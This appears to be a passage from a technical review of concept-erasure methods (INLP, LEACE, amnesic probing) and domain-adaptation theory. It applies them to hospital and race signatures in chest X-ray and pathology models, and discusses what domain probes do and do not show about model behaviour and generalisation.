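If the head has hidden layers, or the code comes from an early layer of the network, there is no single w to inspect. The analyst can erase the hospital from the code, pass the altered code through the rest of the model and compare the outputs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, that does this in rounds:

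1. Fit a linear probe for the hospital.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every code, as in the formula for z′.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered codes and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common hospital.

One round of erasure is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on vectors for English words that lean towards one gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the gender fell from 100% before erasure to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so a head with a hidden layer could have used what remained.

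Each round also removes anything else that lies along the probe's direction. With the code (s + t, s), the first round leaves s + t/2 in both numbers. A second probe can still partly predict the hospital from that, so INLP removes the remaining direction and reduces every code to (0, 0), which erases the signs of disease along with the hospital information.

### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a formula. To defeat logistic regression, LEACE gives every domain the same average code, and it does so with the smallest average squared change that a linear map plus an offset allows. The formula is

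$$r(z)=z-W^{+}PW(z-\mu),$$

where μ is the average code. The matrix W rescales the centred codes so that they vary equally in all directions and the numbers in them are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the domain, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original code.

For two hospitals, this simplifies to

$$r(z)=z-\big(v\cdot(z-\mu)\big)\,\delta,\qquad v=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

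where Σ is the covariance matrix of the codes and δ is the difference between the two hospitals' average codes over all patients. The vector v points in the direction of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe's direction to estimate how far the hospital has moved a code, and then moves the code back along δ. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps.

The table shows the effect on the code (s + t, s), assuming s averages zero and is unrelated to the hospital. Mean Projection is an earlier method that removes the direction δ once. The scores are for a patient with s = 0.3, at hospital A and then at hospital B.

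| Erasure | Code afterwards | Head that adds both numbers | Head that takes the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (s + t, s) | 1.6, −0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| INLP, one round | (s + t/2, s + t/2) | 1.6, −0.4 | 0.8, −0.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mean Projection | (0, s) | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| LEACE | (s, s) | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Only LEACE removes t while leaving everything else in place. Mean Projection also removes the copy of s in the first number, but does less damage than two rounds of INLP. On real word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection prevented linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between words less.

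With two hospitals, LEACE changes a linear head's score by −(w·δ)(v·(z − μ)). If w·δ is zero, no score changes, so erasure adds little to the direct calculation for a linear head. Erasure is more useful for heads with hidden layers and for codes from earlier in the network.

### Amnesic probing and the random control

Any damage to a code can make a model worse, so a fall in accuracy after erasing a property is not enough to show that the model used it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore compared INLP with the removal of an equal number of random directions in *Amnesic Probing*. If INLP did more damage, they took this as evidence that the model uses the property.

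They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which represents each word with 768 numbers. The model had to predict the word itself, which was visible in the input, and it was about 94% accurate before anything was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
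| part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above the baseline, but erasing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than five for random directions. The evidence that the model uses grammatical relations is much weaker, because erasing them with INLP left only 30 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of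 erasure, but six properties are too few to establish that there is none.

A second control gave the model the true value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained its last step. Restoring the 12 parts of speech raised word accuracy to 97.3%, so the loss of that property could account for the damage. Restoring grammatical relations raised it only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information too. Retraining with the extra input also raised the undamaged model's accuracy by three to four points, so full recovery is slightly easier to reach than it appears.

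When Elazar and colleagues hid a word so that the model had to predict it from context, erasing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. The model therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word, but not when it can copy it.

The layer where erasure has its largest effect also depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with visible words, erasing from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had used INLP and found the largest effect at layer 11, so details such as the number of rounds may also matter.

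Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older linear method, while random erasure left it at 0.69. They attribute the larger increase with SAL to damage to other features. The model almost certainly used the part-of-speech information, but these figures don't show exactly how much. *MUtE* (2026) notes the underlying difficulty that many different functions can erase the same property.

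### When erasure makes an innocent head look guilty

Correlation between label and domain makes these errors worse. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) considered a code with separate numbers for the label and the domain. They proved that a domain probe can give weight to the label numbers even when the domain numbers alone separate the domains perfectly. This happens because the probe they analysed chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the domains, and giving weight to the label numbers widens that margin if the label helps to separate the examples closest to the boundary.

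Suppose the code is (s, t) and the tilted probe has direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction changes the first coordinate from s to 0.64s − 0.48t. Before the removal, a head that uses only the first coordinate gives a patient with s = 0.3 a score of 0.3 at either hospital. Afterwards, the score is −0.29 at A and 0.67 at B, so the test itself has made the diagnosis depend on the hospital.

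Kumar and colleagues tested this on heads trained on examples with only one value of the unwanted property, so that training could not reward its use. In one task, the head decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP reduced the head's accuracy to chance whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the erasure data. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, such falls would count as evidence that the head uses the property. Training on one value does not guarantee that a head ignores the other, but it is hard to see why a head that ignored negation would fall to chance.

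The random control does not solve this problem. Random directions mostly miss the label information, while a tilted probe points partly towards it, so INLP would do more damage than random removal even if the head did not use the domain. A better precaution is to fit the erasure method to balanced examples. Another option, suggested by Ravfogel and colleagues, is to fit each round's probe to examples with a single label. Repeated projection can still do damage when the examples are balanced. On Kumar and colleagues' constructed sentences, INLP eventually reduced the head's accuracy to chance even without a correlation.

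When the label and the hospital are correlated, LEACE also removes label information, because the difference between the hospitals' average codes includes the difference between sick and healthy patients. It can also leave information about the hospital within each diagnosis. In the balanced two-sign code, for example, the hospitals have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, but within-label probes can still identify the hospital. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of protection and describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the code and the label.

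A negative result can be wrong as well. The head may use nonlinear traces that remain after linear erasure, or the network may recover the property from other information. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not prove that a model ignores a property, since the model may have a second copy of it or another way to reach the same answer.

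### Changing the hospital instead of erasing it

Erasure can also produce codes unlike any in the training data. Suppose a head with a hidden layer computes s + 1 − t². In every real code, t is +1 or −1 depending on the patient's hospital, so the score is always s. Setting t to zero raises every score by one, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the head uses the hospital. Changing t from +1 to −1 leaves the score unchanged, which correctly indicates that the head doesn't use the hospital.

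*LIBERTy* (2026) raises a related objection. Its experiments with language models used LEACE to estimate the effect of a medical symptom, which can be absent, but not the effect of gender or occupation, where a change replaces one value with another. Hospitals are like occupations in this respect, because every scan comes from some hospital.

The analyst can instead subtract the within-diagnosis δ from each hospital A code to estimate where it might have been at hospital B. For a linear head, this changes the score by w·δ, as before. For any other head, the analyst runs the model on the new code. The method assumes that the hospital shifts all codes with the same diagnosis by the same amount. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary because erasure tests whether a model depends on a property, while setting the property to a chosen value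 tests whether the output changes as predicted.

Barez and colleagues describe a version called activation patching, which copies part of one input's code into another's. The analyst takes a scan from each hospital, replaces the component of the second scan's code along the chosen directions with the first's, and checks whether the output moves as expected. If the directions come from a probe, the test has the weakness described above, since the probe's weights may not point in the direction in which the code changes with the hospital.

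### Editing the input

The most direct test changes the hospital's traces in the X-ray itself and runs the whole model. Let x′ be the edited version of scan x. The effect is the average change in the model's output:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i')-f(x_i)\big).$$

The analyst should also report the average absolute change, because increases for some patients can cancel decreases for others. This test does not require choosing a layer, direction or erasure method, and it covers every route by which the edited feature can affect the output.

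Kumar and colleagues could make such edits on their constructed sentences, where the label was whether a sentence contained a number word and the unwanted property was its length. They changed the length and measured the change in the head's predicted probability. This exposed a further problem with INLP. In data where label and length matched 80% of the time, they tested the head when its accuracy began to fall, a common place to stop. Changing the length altered its prediction by about 25%, more than before any erasure.

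Removing the traces of a hospital from a scan is harder than changing the length of a sentence. An analyst could cover a hospital's text marker with nearby background, or reprocess the image to match the other hospital's contrast. The edit must not change the signs of disease, and a radiologist who doesn't know which version was edited can check this. The analyst can also use a probe to check that the edited scan now resembles those from the other hospital. If the model's output does not change, the conclusion applies only to the edited features, because the hospital may leave other traces. Where possible, scanning the same tissue slide on two machines avoids the need for artificial edits.

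Deleting part of an image has the same weakness as erasing part of a code. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews evidence that the resulting fall in performance reflects both the importance of the deleted content and the model's reaction to an unfamiliar image. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. A control edit of the same size and shape, placed where it does not affect the hospital's traces, helps separate these effects.

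### Race in chest X-ray models

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines whether disease models that encode a patient's race also use it. Gichoya and colleagues had earlier predicted race from the codes of a disease model and warned that such models might rely on race. Glocker and colleagues trained networks on two public collections totalling about 310,000 scans, then fitted new linear heads to predict race from the frozen 1,024-number codes. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two in one of the collections, CheXpert.

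| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

An encoder that had never processed an X-ray scored as well as the disease models, so the probe scores do not show that learning to detect disease made race easier to predict.

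Glocker and colleagues then compared the models' errors across groups. Among Black patients in CheXpert who had a finding, the models wrongly labelled 23% as having none, against a target of 20% for all patients. When the researchers resampled the test scans so that the groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates, the figure was 20%. A difference remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the resampled scans, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

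They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the original, perhaps because race does not help or because the original already used it. In plots of the original network's codes, they saw no separation by race along the main directions of variation, though a head can also use directions with little variation. The head's scores for effusion did differ between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025).

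Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the models used race, but could not rule it out. This conclusion is fair because the difference in effusion scores could come from race, disease severity or label errors, and none of their tests changed the information about race in the code.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how much their performance differs between groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds both encoded attributes and unequal performance in models for X-rays and for images of skin and eyes, and argues that the encoding leads to the unequal performance. A correlation across models is a reason to suspect that they use the attribute, but something else in training could affect both the encoding and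 the performance differences.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the codes that six encoders produced for 230,697 X-rays. None of the encoders had trained on these X-rays. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the code that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, then fitted new classifiers for ten findings such as pneumonia.

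| Attribute | AUC for predicting it from the code | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than sex or race, but removing it had by far the largest effect. The effect of removing an attribute depended mainly on how strongly it was associated with the findings, which explained about half of the variation. Removing race barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070.

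These results show that a new linear classifier can do almost as well without the linear information about race, but not that a classifier already in use does not use it. Kim and colleagues fitted a new classifier after each removal, and it could compensate by using other features. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from biographies, refitting the classifier raised the gap between men and women in its rate of correctly identifying professions from 0.084 to 0.158. The AUC can also stay the same while individual diagnoses change.

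To test a model that a hospital already uses, an analyst should keep its head fixed. If the head is linear, as in the models of Glocker and colleagues, the analyst can estimate δ from Black and White patients matched for diagnosis, severity and age, shift each patient's code by δ, and count how many diagnoses change.

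## What the domain score says about performance on new domains

A model built on a code that reveals the hospital won't necessarily do worse at a new hospital, because the model's head need not use that information. Researchers often infer that it will do worse. *HERO* (2026), which introduces an encoder for images of tumour tissue, warns that if an encoder stores the medical centre, scanner or stain, "any downstream model inherits it", which is too strong as a general rule. A high domain score might still make failure more likely, and a well-known theorem about learning across domains seems to support that view.

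### A limit on the error at a new hospital

Suppose a team trains a pneumonia head on scans from one hospital, the source, and wants to use it at another, the target, where nobody has labelled the scans. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the head's error at the target. For every head c in a class 𝓗, such as all linear classifiers,

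$$\varepsilon_T(c)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(c)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The first term on the right is the head's error rate at the source. The second is half the divergence between the hospitals, which is

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{c,c'\in\mathcal H}\big|P_S(c\ne c')-P_T(c\ne c')\big| .$$

The divergence depends on the pair of heads whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two hospitals. If two linear heads disagree on 5% of source scans and 45% of target scans, half the divergence is at least 0.40. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single head in the class can reach. If the best head is wrong on 2% of source scans and 3% of target scans, λ is 0.05. A team that estimates the divergence from a finite number of scans also has to add a margin for sampling error.

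The proof compares c with c*, the head with the lowest total error. On the target, c can be wrong only where c* is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the three terms.

If the source error is 0.10, the divergence is 0.80 and λ is 0.05, the limit is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.55, which is worse than random guessing. But the head's error at the target could still be 0.10. Suppose the code is (s, t), where s measures signs of disease and t marks the hospital, and the head uses only s. The divergence is then as large as it can be, because other heads could use t, but this head may do equally well at both hospitals. So a large divergence means that the limit can't guarantee good performance, but it doesn't mean that the head will fail.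 In an experiment by Ben-David and colleagues on product reviews, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half on its own, so the limit guaranteed nothing.

### Converting domain accuracy into a distance

Finding the exact divergence for linear classifiers is computationally intractable. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, used a linear domain classifier to approximate it. If the classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of source and target examples, the proxy A-distance is

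$$\hat d_A=2(1-2e).$$

An accuracy of 0.60 means an error of 0.40, which gives a distance of 2(1 − 0.80) = 0.40. Guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 2. The proxy is therefore the probe's accuracy on another scale.

The classifier has to compare the source domain with the target domain. A probe that tells two training hospitals apart does not measure how far they are from a new one, so the team needs scans from the new hospital, though not their diagnoses.

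The proxy can also be too low. Ben-David and colleagues point out that it is a lower bound on the divergence, while a valid limit on the error would need an upper bound. For example, the number u from earlier averages zero at both hospitals but has a standard deviation of 1 at A and 3 at B. Logistic regression on u does no better than chance at telling the hospitals apart, so the proxy is 0. But two heads that diagnose pneumonia when u is above −1.57 and above 1.57, respectively, disagree on 88% of the scans at A and 40% at B. Half the divergence is the difference between these rates, about 0.48.

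The 2006 paper tested the proxy on a program that labels words with their parts of speech. The program learned from 100 labelled sentences of financial news and then labelled biomedical abstracts. The table compares the original features with two ways of reducing them to 200 numbers. One used random weights, and the other, structural correspondence learning, described words by how often they occur with features common to both kinds of text. The domain accuracies are calculated from the published distances.

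| Code | Loss on financial news | Proxy A-distance | Domain accuracy | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 94.9% | 25.3% |
| random weights | 0.254 | 0.223 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 55.3% | 21.6% |

The two shorter codes hid the domain almost equally well, but the random code had more than twice the error of the other. (According to the paper's text, the random code's error was much lower than that of the original features, but the table shows the reverse.) The random code also did badly on financial news, so the label score would have revealed the problem. Structural correspondence learning removed nearly all the domain information that a linear classifier could find, but the error fell by only 3.7 points.

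### Matched domains with opposite labels

A low domain score and a low source error together do not guarantee a low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with an example where the input is a single number x. In hospital terms, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0 at the source hospital, and patients are ill if x is above −0.5. At the target hospital, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and patients are ill if x is below 1.5. The rule "ill if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes at either hospital.

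Now let the encoder add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. The codes at both hospitals are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell the hospitals apart. But a code of 0.8 belongs to an ill patient at the source (x = −0.2) and a healthy one at the target (x = 1.8). The same reversal happens at every value, so any prediction is right at one hospital and wrong at the other:

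$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T=1 .$$

A head that is perfect at the source is always wrong at the target. The theorem still holds, because matching the hospitals raised λ from 0 to 1. The team would need diagnoses from the target to detect this increase. It could then fit a domain probe to the ill patients alone. Ill patients' codes are above 0.5 at the source and below 0.5 at the target, so the probe would identify the hospital perfectly.

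*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that discarding information can bring domains closer while adding an error that nobody can observe. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives an example where matching the domains makes predictions worse than random guessing, even though ordinary training on the source would have worked on the target. It also shows that matching the codes separately within each class can rule out every useful code.

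These constructions prove that matching can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. The encoder in the first example treats the two hospitals in exactly the way that reverses the diagnoses, and real training may rarely produce such an encoder.

### When the disease rates differ

Different disease rates cause a more ordinary problem. If the codes have the same distribution at both hospitals, any head will diagnose pneumonia equally often at both. The pneumonia rates at the two hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied were 34.2% and 1.2%. A head's error rate at each hospital is at least the gap between the share of patients it diagnoses with pneumonia and the share who have it, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33%. A head that diagnosed no one with pneumonia would have a total of 35.4%, which is hardly worse.

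Zhao and colleagues proved a general version that also covers codes that match imperfectly:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(D(Y_S,Y_T)-D(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 .$$

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Y is the labels and Z is the codes. The result applies when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the codes do. For perfectly matched codes and the pneumonia rates used in the direct calculation, it gives a minimum total error of only about 8%. The direct calculation gives a much higher minimum.

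Zhao and colleagues also trained networks adversarially to transfer between three collections of digit images whose digit frequencies differ. Accuracy on the target rose quickly at first and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source kept improving. The theorem predicts such a decline, although long adversarial training could also reduce accuracy in other ways.

### Better transfer with a higher domain score

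Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, found that a code can reveal the domain more clearly and still transfer better. They trained a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore a review's features after a random part of them is removed, on unlabelled Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They then trained a linear sentiment classifier on one category and tested it on another.

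The average error on the other category was 24.3% with the original features, 21.3% with an earlier method designed to align the categories, and 16.7% with the learned code. Yet the proxy A-distance was higher with the learned code than with the original features, so a linear classifier could tell the categories apart more easily. Glorot and colleagues called this surprising because they had expected worse transfer based on the theory.

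They suggested that the encoder had separated sentiment from product category, and tested this with classifiers that use as few features as possible. Six of these classifiers distinguished pairs of categories and five predicted sentiment. With the learned code, far fewer features were used for both tasks. This fits their explanation, although such classifiers choose somewhat arbitrarily among correlated features. The encoder had also been trained on unlabelled reviews from the target category, so that category was new only to the sentiment classifier.

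The Variational Fair Autoencoder was designed to hide the category of such reviews, and its sentiment accuracy on a second category ranged from 72.0% to 85.0%. The learned code of Glorot and colleagues averaged 83.3%. The comparison is rough because the data and training differed, but it gives no evidence that hiding the category was necessary for good transfer.

This result and the product-review finding of Ben-David and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Ben-David and colleagues kept the features the same and changed the source category, and they found higher errors on clothing reviews when the source was more distant. Glorot and colleagues kept the categories the same and changed the code. A domain score may help a team decide which existing hospital's data to train on, and still be a poor way to choose between two encoders.

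### Domain scores for 22 training methods

In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) report probing networks trained with 22 methods, though their results table lists 21. Most of the methods aim to improve accuracy on new domains. The data were rotated digits, coloured digits, PACS images and VLCS images. The domains in VLCS are the datasets that its images came from. For each domain in turn, they trained a network on the others, fitted linear probes to identify the training domains, and measured label accuracy on the domain left out.

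Most of the probes identified the domain better than chance, though only slightly better on coloured digits. On rotated digits, two methods did almost equally well on new angles but had very different domain scores.

| Method | Label accuracy on new angles | Domain score, last layer (chance 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| CDANN, trained against an adversary that also knows the class | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| CORAL, which penalises differences in how the code's numbers vary together | 0.98 | 0.26 |

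Choosing the code with the lower domain score would have improved accuracy by at most one point, which is within the variation between angles. A linear probe also recovered more domain information from CDANN's code, even though CDANN is trained to hide the domain from an adversary.

The domain score changed with depth. On rotated digits it fell towards the later layers, while on PACS and VLCS it rose to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell. Zhu and colleagues write that information about the domain is guaranteed not to decrease from one block of the network to the next. Their formula correctly gives the opposite:

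$$I(z^{(i)};d)\;\ge\;I(z^{(i+1)};d).$$

A later block cannot add domain information, only make it easier for a linear classifier to read, as their next sentence correctly says.

They also calculated correlations between the domain score and accuracy on the left-out domain, both across the left-out domains within each method and across methods. The table gives the results for the last layer.

| Data | Methods with a positive correlation | Correlation between methods |
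|---|---|---|
| rotated digits | 21 of 21 | 0.03 |
| coloured digits | 20 of 21 | 0.26 |
| PACS | 20 of 21 | 0.66 |
| VLCS | 4 of 21 | 0.87 |

The domain score has no consistent relationship with accuracy on new domains. Within methods, a higher domain score usually went with better performance on the new domain for three datasets and with worse performance for VLCS. Between methods, however, VLCS had the strongest positive correlation. Most of these correlations were positive, the opposite of what the common inference would predict.

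The correlations within methods are based on very few points, apparently one per left-out domain, so only four for PACS. They may also reflect which domain was left out more than they reflect the code. If the left-out angle is in the middle of the range, the remaining angles are further apart and easier to distinguish. The new angle is also easier to classify, because the network has seen angles on both sides of it. Both scores would then rise together even if domain information had no effect on accuracy.

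Failed training could explain the strong correlation across methods on VLCS. Four methods had an accuracy of 0.44 to 0.53 on this dataset, while the rest had 0.65 or more. If those four produced codes with little information of any kind, both of their scores would be low. Zhu and colleagues excluded the same four methods from this comparison on PACS because their accuracy was far from published values, but they list no exclusions for VLCS.

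### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology provides the strongest evidence that hospital information can harm diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues predicted the medical centre from the codes and also traced individual errors to it. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the cancer type of image patches and, when it was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this check to two cancer types with patches from all five centres, so if the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. For the encoder Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

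This connects the hospital signature to particular mistakes, which a domain probe cannot do. But a nearest-neighbour classifier uses every direction in the code, while a linear head can give no weight to the direction that encodes the centre. De Jong and colleagues therefore also checked logistic regression and found that it more often misclassified the patches on which the nearest-neighbour classifier made centre-related errors. This is weaker evidence, because patches that are hard for any classifier would produce the same pattern.

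They also measured how the codes are arranged, using a robustness index. Among the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, the index is the number with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. It was 1.2 for the encoder Virchow2 and 0.88 for the encoder UNI, so the centre shaped UNI's code more strongly. The domain score did not reflect this difference, because logistic regression predicted the centre with 95.7% accuracy from one version of Virchow2's code and 95.6% from UNI's.

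Encoders with higher centre accuracy also tended to have higher cancer-type accuracy. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the cancer predictions rely on features of the centre. The correlation could also arise because some codes preserve more detail of every kind. The data included ten patches from each slide, and if the cross-validation put patches from one slide in different folds, a code that encodes slide identity would have done better on both tasks.

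In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended this work to 20 encoders, with 28 types of tissue or disease from 34 centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' codes with 88% to 98% accuracy. The robustness scores varied much more, from 0.463 to 0.877 according to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Encoders with lower robustness scores generalised less well. Such scores also seem fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* used a related measure and ranked 20 encoders in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

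In one case BIFOLD describes, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. This kind of error requires both a code that reveals the hospital and a head trained on data in which the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

If hospital signatures cause such errors, removing them should help, but the results so far are mixed. Kömen and colleagues reduced the risk of errors, but did not eliminate it, by adjusting the images' colours and correcting the codes for differences between centres. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, made the hospital much harder to predict from an unchanged encoder's output. Disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on data from outside the training domains.

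*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Linear probes were trained to detect tumours at some institutions and tested at others. Adjusting the stain colours made little difference, and adversarial training to align the institutions generally lowered performance. Neither method closed much of the performance gap between familiar and new institutions. Zhao and colleagues' theorem suggests one possible reason, which is that aligning institutions with different proportions of tumour patches would remove information about tumours.

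Fine-tuning the encoder can considerably rearrange the codes. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised every tested encoder's average robustness index, by 0.048 to 0.366, with only small changes in how well neighbouring codes matched by class. The index describes neighbourhoods in the code, so a higher value still has to be checked against diagnostic performance at hospitals left out of training. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and instead trains the downstream model to be robust to technical variation. The hospital can then still be decoded from the code but have less influence on the diagnosis.
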